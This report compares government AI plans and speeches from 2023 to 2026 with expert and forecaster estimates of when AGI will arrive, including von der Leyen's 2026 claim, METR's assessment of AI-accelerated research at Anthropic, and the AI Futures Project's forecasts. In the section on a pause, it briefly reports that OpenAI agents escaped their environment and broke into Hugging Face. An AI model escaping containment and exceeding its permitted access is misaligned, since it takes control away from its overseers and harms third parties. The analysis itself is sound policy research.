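The table separates the documents by what made the subject urgent for their authors. The last column uses the published ESPAI result from 2023.

| Document | Reason for urgency | Date for AGI | Period or deadline | Chance of HLMI by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research plan (May 2023) | Present systems | None | No end date | None |
| UK paper and scenarios (October 2023) | Present systems, and possible AGI by 2030 | 2025 to never | 2030 | 16% |
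| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Present systems and their successors | None | Mostly within a year | Under 10% |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Present systems and the pace of change | None | Next meeting in 2024 | Under 10% |
| House of Lords report (February 2024) | Present systems | None | Early 2027 | 10% |
| Senate roadmap (May 2024) | Mostly present systems | Asks for an estimate | No end date | None |
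| EU AI Act (August 2024) | Present systems | None | Review by August 2029 | 14% |
| National Security Memorandum (October 2024) | Current trends | None | Mostly within a year | Under 10% |
| US-China Commission (November 2024) | AGI itself, and rivalry with China | None, but apparently near | No end date | None |
| House task force (December 2024) | Present systems | None | No end date | None |

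No useful gap in years from the survey's median can be calculated for any of these documents. Even the British range is too wide, since it starts 22 years before that median and has no end date.

Only the US-China Commission based its main proposal on the arrival of AGI, and that proposal would be the most wasteful if AGI turned out to be distant. The rules based on present systems avoid this problem. A duty to test each new model is useful on any timeline, and officials can impose it without defending a forecast. But such rules work only if each generation of models improves on the last by little enough for testers and legislators to keep up. GO-Science acknowledged that this might not happen, and none of the documents gave a probability.

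## 2025: some officials name near dates and most plans name none

On May 20, 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning "already next year". In the same address, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she recalled that during the last budget negotiations the EU had expected this "around 2050". Her new date was specific and near, whereas official texts had mostly become vaguer about timing since 2016.

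She did not define "approach human reasoning". If she meant AGI, the gap between 2026 and the latest ESPAI median for HLMI, 2047, is −21 years. But a system could approach human reasoning and still fall well short of HLMI, so the true gap is smaller. Her wording is too vague to show by how much.

### "Some expect" becomes "we expect"

Three months earlier, von der Leyen had attributed the same forecast to other people. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February, she told other leaders that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year, as a few heads of AI companies did. In May she said "we" instead of "some" and added the contrast with 2050, but the near date was almost the same.

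Little else in the Paris speech suggests that she was preparing for such models. She said that the AI race had only begun and that Europe should focus on bringing AI into particular industries. She also announced €50 billion to add to €150 billion pledged by companies and investors, but such spending makes sense on almost any timeline.

In the budget speech, she used the 2026 date to argue for a more flexible EU budget, saying that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. Her argument required only that forecasts had changed a lot. A move from 2050 to 2035 would have supported it almost as well, so her staff may have had little reason to check the year carefully.

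### The scientists' letter and the Commission's evidence

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the claim. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually supplied sources and quotations. On November 10, the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen with 73 signatories from Europe and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, the letter had more than 200 signatories.

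The letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces in part, calls her statement "unscientific and inaccurate". The signatories wrote that she had relied on claims by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which they dismissed as marketing driven by profit and ideology rather than "empirical evidence and formal proof". No forecast of AGI, early or late, could meet a standard of formal proof, but the objection about financial interests is fair.

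The Commission had more sources than the letter implied. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), its reply also cited the professional knowledge of Commission staff, the scientific literature and a fourth person, Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, a professor in Montreal who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has been one of the most prominent people warning about AI's dangers. His inclusion weakens the charge that the Commission had listened only to people with something to sell, although the other three people it cited still fit that description.

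Even so, the statements of those four people are poor support for 2026 as an expected date. Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that human-level AI could be a few years or decades away. Huang said in 2024 that AI might pass any human test within about five years. Amodei gave the same date as the speech, but he had written "as early as" 2026. Von der Leyen presented the early end of his forecast as what the Commission expected.

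It is also unclear whether anyone consulted these sources before the speech. L'Indipendente reports that the reply took about three months and contained a link associated with ChatGPT, and that the ICCL complained about the link to the European Ombudsman. If officials used a chatbot to find support for the claim afterwards, the sources would not explain why von der Leyen made it in May.

A Commission spokesperson then narrowed the claim. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson says the Commission is not predicting human-level AI next year and means only that progress is faster than older forecasts suggested. The spokesperson also says plans should prepare for different scenarios and not depend on forecasts made five or ten years ago. The spokesperson's reading of the speech is possible, since "approaching" human reasoning differs from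 reaching it, but few listeners would have taken "we expect" as a statement about old forecasts. Under that reading, the Commission's position implies no date for AGI. The forecast's poor sourcing makes it weak evidence but does not show that it was wrong.

### Was 2050 ever the EU's date?

The first half of von der Leyen's comparison has even less support. No known EU document from 2019 or 2020 gives 2050 as the date for human-level AI. The EU texts from those years that discuss human-level AI treat it as remote, unpredictable or outside their scope.

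The most skeptical document was a March 2019 briefing for the European Parliament. In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, Boucher (2019) contrasted AI that helps diagnose cancer with self-replicating robots that could have extreme effects on humanity "centuries from now", a future he called speculative and unlikely. The example indicates how Parliament's researchers framed the longer term, but it doesn't give a date for AGI, because self-replicating robots are far more exotic than AGI.

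Two months later, the Commission had a report on jobs, *Future of Work* (2019), which Michel Servoz wrote for von der Leyen's predecessor, Jean-Claude Juncker. Servoz argued from earlier waves of automation that fears of massive job losses were unfounded in the longer term, because new kinds of work would appear. He acknowledged that AI could be much more disruptive than earlier technologies, depending on how far and how fast it developed. Like the passages on work in China's 2017 plan, this reads as the view of someone who did not expect machines to do every job within the next couple of decades, but the executive summary gives no year.

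The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published two relevant reports in 2020, each with a notice that it did not state Commission policy. In *Historical Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, Delipetrev, Tsinaraki and Kostić (2020) wrote that there was "nothing like an AGI" yet and that superintelligence belonged to science fiction. They thought the field could face another collapse in funding and interest or an even greater boom. Their list of bold predictions includes one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected AI to reach human levels by around 2029.

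In the other report, *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo rated AI products on a nine-step scale from basic research to working in the market. They rated ordinary voice assistants 7 to 9, and assistants that could hold a professional conversation on any topic 1 to 3. Two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which met much of the latter description. The researchers had warned that people were "terribly bad at predicting" what AI would do even in the short term. They also called "human-level machine intelligence" a dubious term that nobody could properly evaluate. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey as one way to study AI's future, so at least some people in the Commission's service knew of the expert dates.

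A column on the website of EIT Digital, which the EU co-funds, predicts AGI "well before 2050". Its author bets on this date because computers' processing power keeps growing, but admits that processing power might not be enough. The column is undated and does not represent the Commission's position.

Some forecasters did name 2050, including Cotra and the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and an official may well have mentioned it in a meeting that left no public record. Von der Leyen took office only in December 2019, a year and a half after the Commission first proposed the 2021–2027 budget, so she may also have been repeating what others remembered. Her 2050 date is best treated as a recollection from 2025, and the documents from the time support only an open timeline.

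She was right that forecasts had moved to much earlier dates, both in the ESPAI and on Metaculus. But in the jump from 2050 to 2026, the first date comes from an undocumented memory and the second is at the most optimistic end of the current range.

### The forecasts available that spring

The most useful summary for an official in 2025 was the review by 80,000 Hours, which compared the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving. The groups defined AGI differently, and only the first two forecasts date from 2025.

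| Group | Forecast made | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 |
| Machine-learning researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | About 2032 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 |

On this reading, even the company leaders gave AGI only a one-in-four chance by 2026. If von der Leyen's sentence was a forecast of AGI, she was more optimistic than these leaders, whose optimism the scientists were complaining about.

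80,000 Hours concluded that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion and that the forecasts could neither establish it nor rule it out. The review compares the situation to an airplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. A passenger who heard that the experts disagreed would not board. The comparison shows why officials should not have treated the lack of consensus as permission to ignore early dates. It is less useful for deciding what they should have done instead, because avoiding AI is harder for a government than skipping a flight is for a passenger.

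By 2025, an official also had reason to think that 2047 was too late. 80,000 Hours expected the ESPAI researchers to give earlier dates in 2025 than they had in 2023. In 2022, the researchers had thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later they moved that date to 2025, though existing systems could arguably do it already. Their answers also conflicted, because they gave HLMI about a 25% chance by the early 2030s but gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though HLMI would include that job.

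Metaculus forecasters, unlike some other groups, moved toward slightly later dates. Their median for the harder question was 2031 in January 2025 and had risen to 2033 by February 2026. During the same period, von der Leyen dropped "some" from her forecast.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, was the best-known case for a very early date. In it, a company builds a system in early 2027 that programs better than its best engineers. The company sets many copies to work on AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, and machines far beyond human ability exist by about the end of the year. The early date depends on this feedback loop, and progress would be slower if research also needs something that extra programmers can't supply, such as computing power for experiments.

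According to 80,000 Hours, a forecast by co-author Eli Lifland and others gave superhuman programmers roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, so the scenario's title year was not a firm prediction. The team later moved its dates further out. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May that he had read the scenario.

A smaller survey from February and March 2025 gives indirect evidence of when specialists expected AGI. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters when computers would become capable of subjective experience. The median answers were a 20% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Since 89% of participants thought such "digital minds" were unlikely to come before AGI, most of them probably expected AGI earlier than those dates. But the survey does not give a date for AGI, and Caviola and Saad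 warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

### What the adopted plans contained

Governments published several major AI plans in 2025, and none of them set a date for AGI. The first was Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January and written by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised the government. Ministers agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030. Clifford wrote that if progress continued at the rate of the previous five years, AI would be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029. That forecast could come true with or without AGI.

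The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July, two months after Vance's interview. It proposes more than 90 actions, most without deadlines, to speed up development, build infrastructure and compete with China. Officials wrote that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", for example by helping with cyberattacks or weapons. They also told the Labor Department to plan for a range of possible effects on jobs. Both passages respond to uncertainty about how capable AI will become, but they are too general to imply a year. The plan also has no end date, so its implied timeline is open.

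China's State Council released its "AI Plus" policy in August. The policy calls for adoption of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. These targets cover how widely people use AI and include almost nothing about how capable it will be. As in 2017, the State Council expected people to keep working alongside machines. It asked officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation toward areas that create jobs.

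In the published ESPAI figures, the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2035 was 26%, and Metaculus forecasters put the chance of their version of general AI by then above 50%. China's planners had extended their timetable into a period when forecasters saw a substantial chance of general AI, and they again included no alternative plan in case it arrived.

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 said that the next generation of leading models should bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane (2025) quote this passage in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* and object that it turns speculation into policy. But the word "towards" commits the Commission to very little, since a model can bring AGI closer and still leave it 20 years away. The EU also wanted to triple its data-center capacity within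 five to seven years, a goal that fits growing demand for ordinary AI services just as well as an expectation of AGI.

In October, the Commission followed with the Apply AI strategy to encourage companies and public bodies to use AI. It asked them to adopt an "AI first" policy and consider AI as a possible solution whenever they made strategic decisions. The strategy's roughly €1 billion in funding came from programs that run to 2027. Within eight months, the Commission had described AGI as where the technology was heading, its president had expected something like it in 2026, and its spokesperson had denied predicting it.

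Other ministers also made bolder claims than those in the plans. Shrishak and Birhane quote Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who said that machines were surpassing humans for the first time in "our intelligence". Taken literally, his statement means that this was already happening.

In December's defense authorization act, which ordered the committee on advanced AI described earlier, the US Congress named no date but asked for a study of how the technology might develop over several time horizons, including a path to AGI. The report is due a month after the end of the year von der Leyen had named. The act is the only one of the year's legal or budgetary texts that assigned anyone to examine the timing of AGI.

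The table uses the 2023 ESPAI figures for HLMI and the January 2025 Metaculus figures for the harder question, with linear interpolation between the published years.

| Speech or document | Date for advanced AI | Gap from ESPAI median | Target year or deadline | ESPAI chance by then | Metaculus chance by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's budget speech (May) | 2026, loosely defined | −21 years at most | 2026 | Under 10% | Under 25% |
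| UK, AI Opportunities Action Plan (January) | None | None | 2030 | 16% | 44% |
| US, AI Action Plan (July) | None | None | None | None | None |
| China, AI Plus (August) | None | None | 2027, 2030 and 2035 | 10%, 16% and 26% | 25%, 44% and over 50% |
| EU, Apply AI strategy (October) | None | None | 2027 | 10% | 25% |
| US, defense authorization act (December) | None | None | January 2027 | Under 10% | Under 25% |

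In 2016, an American official's speech and the government's report would both have put general AI decades away. By 2025, von der Leyen's remarks suggested that officials expected advanced AI two decades earlier than the median researcher did, but the adopted plans gave no basis for calculating a gap. The plans carry more authority because governments act on them, so it would be wrong to say that official timelines in general had become shorter than the experts'.

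### How the International AI Safety Report describes timing

One official project was meant to describe what scientists knew about the pace of progress. After the Bletchley summit, governments asked Bengio to chair a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. About 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel. None of the review's three editions so far gives a year for AGI.

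In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that some experts thought progress could be slow, while others thought it could be rapid or extremely rapid. They gave a number only for the resources going into AI. If trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023.

The first full edition came out in January 2025, two weeks before von der Leyen spoke in Paris. It kept the range of possible progress from slow to extremely rapid, now for "the coming months and years", and extended the computing trend to 2030, when the increase over 2023 could reach 10,000-fold. After the text was finished in early December, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done much better on hard tests of mathematics, programming and science. Bengio added a note before publication saying that progress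 might stay fast or even accelerate. Later that year, his team began to issue short updates between editions because the field was changing too quickly for an annual report.

The Commission could have cited this report, whose advisers the EU had helped choose, instead of three executives. The report supported the spokesperson's argument for planning around several scenarios, but not the claim of "already next year".

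In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and his colleagues gave a clearer time frame. They considered it plausible that, between then and 2030, progress would slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Shortages of data or energy could cause the slowdown, and the acceleration resembles the mechanism in *AI 2027*. They did not say how likely each path was, so planners who wanted probabilities still had to get them from surveys and forecasting platforms.

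## 2026: official positions as forecasts range from 2027 to 2050

In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI in 2050. By November, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thought AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers before the end of 2027. American officials spent much of that autumn arguing about whether AI development should slow down, and their best-known statements gave no year for AGI.

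### A panel that expects AGI in 2050

LEAP began monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the project began because few people had systematically mapped the full range of opinion on AI. The ESPAI surveys draw a new sample each time, so a shift in their median may only reflect who replied. LEAP returns to the same people, which makes it easier to tell whether they have changed their minds.

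LEAP's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Under its definition of AGI, a commercial system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is still easier to meet than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and lets a system cost up to five times as much as a person. LEAP's experts nevertheless gave a slightly later date for AGI than the 2047 that machine-learning researchers gave for HLMI in 2023.

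The true difference is larger, because the 2050 date applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without that condition, AGI becomes 50% likely when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% chance by 2050 and 75% chance by 2065, so a straight line between the two gives a year of roughly 2057. The same calculation lowers their 25% chance by 2039 to 20%, and their 75% chance by 2065 to 60%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

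The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. In the 2022 tournament, their median for AGI was about 2077. The definitions differ and the 2022 figure was unconditional, but the shift is still large for a group that used to be far more skeptical than the experts.

Panelists also rated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but the experts' answers on AGI imply only about a 22% chance of AGI by then. Some of the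 difference may come from comparing an average with a median. Some experts may also think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. If they are right, a government that plans only around an AGI date would start too late.

Opinions had shifted only a little since the first wave, nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

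One of the wave's short-range forecasts was nearly met before the survey closed. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task takes a person. The median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected models to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2028.

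LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July, asked about the benefits of AI under slow and rapid progress, and its published highlights contain no new date for AGI. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes critics' objections to the wording of a LEAP question about such scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. That would be a boom, but far short of the explosive growth that some forecasters associate with AGI.

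### Metaculus moves back to 2030

On Metaculus, sometime between July and October, the median forecast for the harder question on general AI was November 8, 2030. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI by that question's definition by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. Their median for the easier question was September 3, 2027, compared with June 2028 in a reading from earlier that year.

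The median for the harder question had reached 2033 in February 2026, then fell by more than two years within months. This returned it to about where it had been in early 2025, when Metaculus showed a median of April 2030. An official who checked the site only in early 2025 and after the fall would have seen almost the same date.

A smaller group of 357 users gave a median forecast of 28 months for the time between the easier milestone and superintelligence. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the harder milestone, even though that milestone is supposed to be well short of superintelligence. Medians from different groups don't have to be consistent, but the mismatch is a reason not to take the exact months seriously.

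Metaculus users gave an 11% chance that the developer of the first AGI would be part of a government project. Their median date for the launch of a national effort toward AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects, like the one the US-China Commission wanted, was February 2028. Fewer than 100 people answered each question.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied the evidence that most changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. It was confident that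 faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

METR's main measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the author of the biological anchors model, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why a doubling would mean a very large change for individual researchers:

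1. A model's overall capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

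2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. On the simple assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, the output of research grows with the square root of the labor put in. To get two to three times the output from more labor alone, a company needs four to nine times the labor.

3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore guesses that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Informal reports from the company's staff put it at about twelvefold.

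The calculation shows what METR's estimate would require, but the estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where progress may be easier than in messier work. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations.

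Staff estimates of their own speed-up are even weaker evidence. In April, Anthropic employees reported that AI made them four times as fast at coding on average, while an experiment that METR published in February found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times for its participants. METR thought its figures were too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The true figure for Anthropic was probably between the two, which is a wide range to base a forecast on.

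### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
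|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The group is known for forecasting early dates, but one of the three gave a 10% chance that automated coding would not arrive until after October 2070.

Their preferred simple model uses the extra speed that AI gives a programmer, which is the speed-up minus one. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, an extra speed of 1. He thought this extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20, or an extra speed of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The model is easy to check, but the date depends on the assumed doubling time, and Kokotajlo's five months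 was a compromise between the faster rate suggested by staff surveys and the slower rate his colleagues believed.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved to a more demanding milestone and an earlier date in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. A company would choose such a system alone over the world's best human research team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this milestone only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

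From METR's figures, they calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. They estimated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, they had judged that events were moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to get from 1.7 to a date. A straight-line projection of how good AI is at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027. Projecting the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and projecting staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those histories was February 2027, but it was later when they also required a slower pace in May.

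The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, and errors in those would affect several at once. Before November, the forecasters' own model had given an acceleration this large a probability below 4%, even on its most aggressive settings. They treated the surprise mainly as a sign that their model was wrong, which may be correct, but a surprising measurement is also more likely to be mistaken. They wrote that METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 times. In that case, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 times, and the case for 2027 would be considerably weaker. The forecasters said they had published quickly because of the urgency and that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

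### Why the dates are more than 20 years apart

The table collects the year's forecasts. The second row removes LEAP's condition by the method described above.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May | AGI, if the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2039 | 2050 |
| LEAP experts, unconditional | April–May | The same, without the condition | About 2042 | About 2057 |
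| LEAP superforecasters | April–May | AGI, with the condition | Not published | 2047 |
| Metaculus, harder question | July–October | Bundle of tests | March 2028 | November 2030 |
| Metaculus, easier question | July–October | Smaller bundle of tests | September 2026 | September 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Not published | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Not published | Around the end of 2027 |

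The forecast dates vary partly because they are for different events. An AI that does AI research better than people might still be poor at law or accounting, so it should arrive before AGI. But the AI Futures Project's other milestone, automating all white-collar work, is about as demanding as LEAP's AGI. LEAP also has requirements about price, commercial release and the panel's agreement, which might delay its date by a few years but can hardly explain a gap of more than twenty.

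LEAP's experts also answered half a year before METR's assessment and before AI systems solved several famous problems in mathematics that autumn, so they would probably give earlier dates now. But the AI Futures Project's August forecasts also came before that news, and they already gave much earlier dates than LEAP's.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from who answered and what they believe about automated research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Someone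 who expects each improvement in AI to speed up the next has reason to think AGI is close once AI does much of the research, while someone who expects experiments, data or practical work to slow progress might move the date by only a few years on the same evidence.

METR's finding is directly relevant to this disagreement, but it covers only one company for one year. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That makes a forecast of 2050 harder to defend, though METR's range is wide enough that it is also hard to be confident in 2027.

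### Washington argues about a pause

In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), their statement, has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It says that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but it does not ask for an immediate slowdown. A government could reasonably agree to the request without accepting any forecast date, because the tools would take time to develop and nobody would have to use them.

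The administration's main objection to a slowdown was that China would not slow down too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI had paused part of its development work. The article quotes the Treasury's answer to calls for a slowdown: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that President Trump gave the same reason. This argument implies no timeline, because it assumes only that a lead in AI is very valuable, which could be true whether AGI is two years away or twenty.

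Trump's position on AI's risks changed several times in the autumn. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

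None of these statements dates advanced AI. The "hoax" remark is about danger, and a president could believe that superintelligence is both imminent and harmless. The task force is slightly better evidence, because it gives officials a job to do. In 2016, the White House wrote that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Ten years later, a president used the word in the name of a task force and assigned that task force to the head of the intelligence services. This suggests that the administration considered very advanced AI a present concern, though the name may not mean much if it was chosen for publicity.

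In December 2025, when Metaculus forecasters were moving toward later dates, Congress had already ordered more specific work. The Defense Department committee must report on advanced AI by January 31, 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will overtake human AI researchers in the same year that Congress receives this report, its first official study of the path to AGI.

The public wanted more from the government on AI than it was getting. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. These results are evidence of political pressure for precautions, but little evidence of when people expect AGI.

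### What people in national security expect

Official documents rarely show what the people behind them believe. *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey published in September 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, offers some evidence for the United States. It comes from a project the think tank launched in October 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The 111 respondents were current and former civilian officials, military officers, and academic or technical specialists. The think tank says 93% had done some work on AI policy, risk or strategy.

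In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili reports that most of the 111 expected AGI-like systems "within a few very short years" and superintelligence soon afterwards. More than half put the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they considered acceptable.

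These answers are much closer to Metaculus's forecasts than to LEAP's. The survey can't show what the typical official expects, because the sample mixes officials with outsiders and people worried about AI may have been more willing to respond, especially to a survey backed by a campaign group. Still, some people in and around the American security establishment expect AGI soon even though the government's public statements give no date, so the lack of a date is poor evidence that officials think AGI is far off.

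### Planning periods in China and Europe

China's 15th five-year plan runs from 2026 to 2030, and the EU's next seven-year budget runs from 2028 to 2034. Both follow fixed cycles, so their end dates are no evidence of when officials expect AGI. The periods still show how much might happen before officials next have to write a plan.

The table gives the forecast chance of AGI, or of Metaculus's harder milestone, by the end of each period. The LEAP figures come from assuming that the experts' conditional probability rises in a straight line from zero in 2026 to 25% in 2039, then multiplying it by the 80% chance they gave of the condition being met.

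| Official period or deadline | Ends | LEAP experts | Metaculus, harder question |
|---|---|---|---|
| US steering committee's report to Congress | January 2027 | About 1% | Well under 25% |
| China, 15th five-year plan | 2030 | 6% | 51% |
| EU, next budget | 2034 | 12% | 68% |

Planners in Beijing could therefore consider general AI by the end of 2030 either very unlikely or about as likely as not, depending on which forecast they use. When China's State Council published its 2017 plan, estimates of the chance that general AI would arrive by then ranged from 5% to 16%. Nine years later, the low estimate has barely changed and the high one has tripled. A government can no longer rely on a single estimate without much risk, as it could have in 2017.

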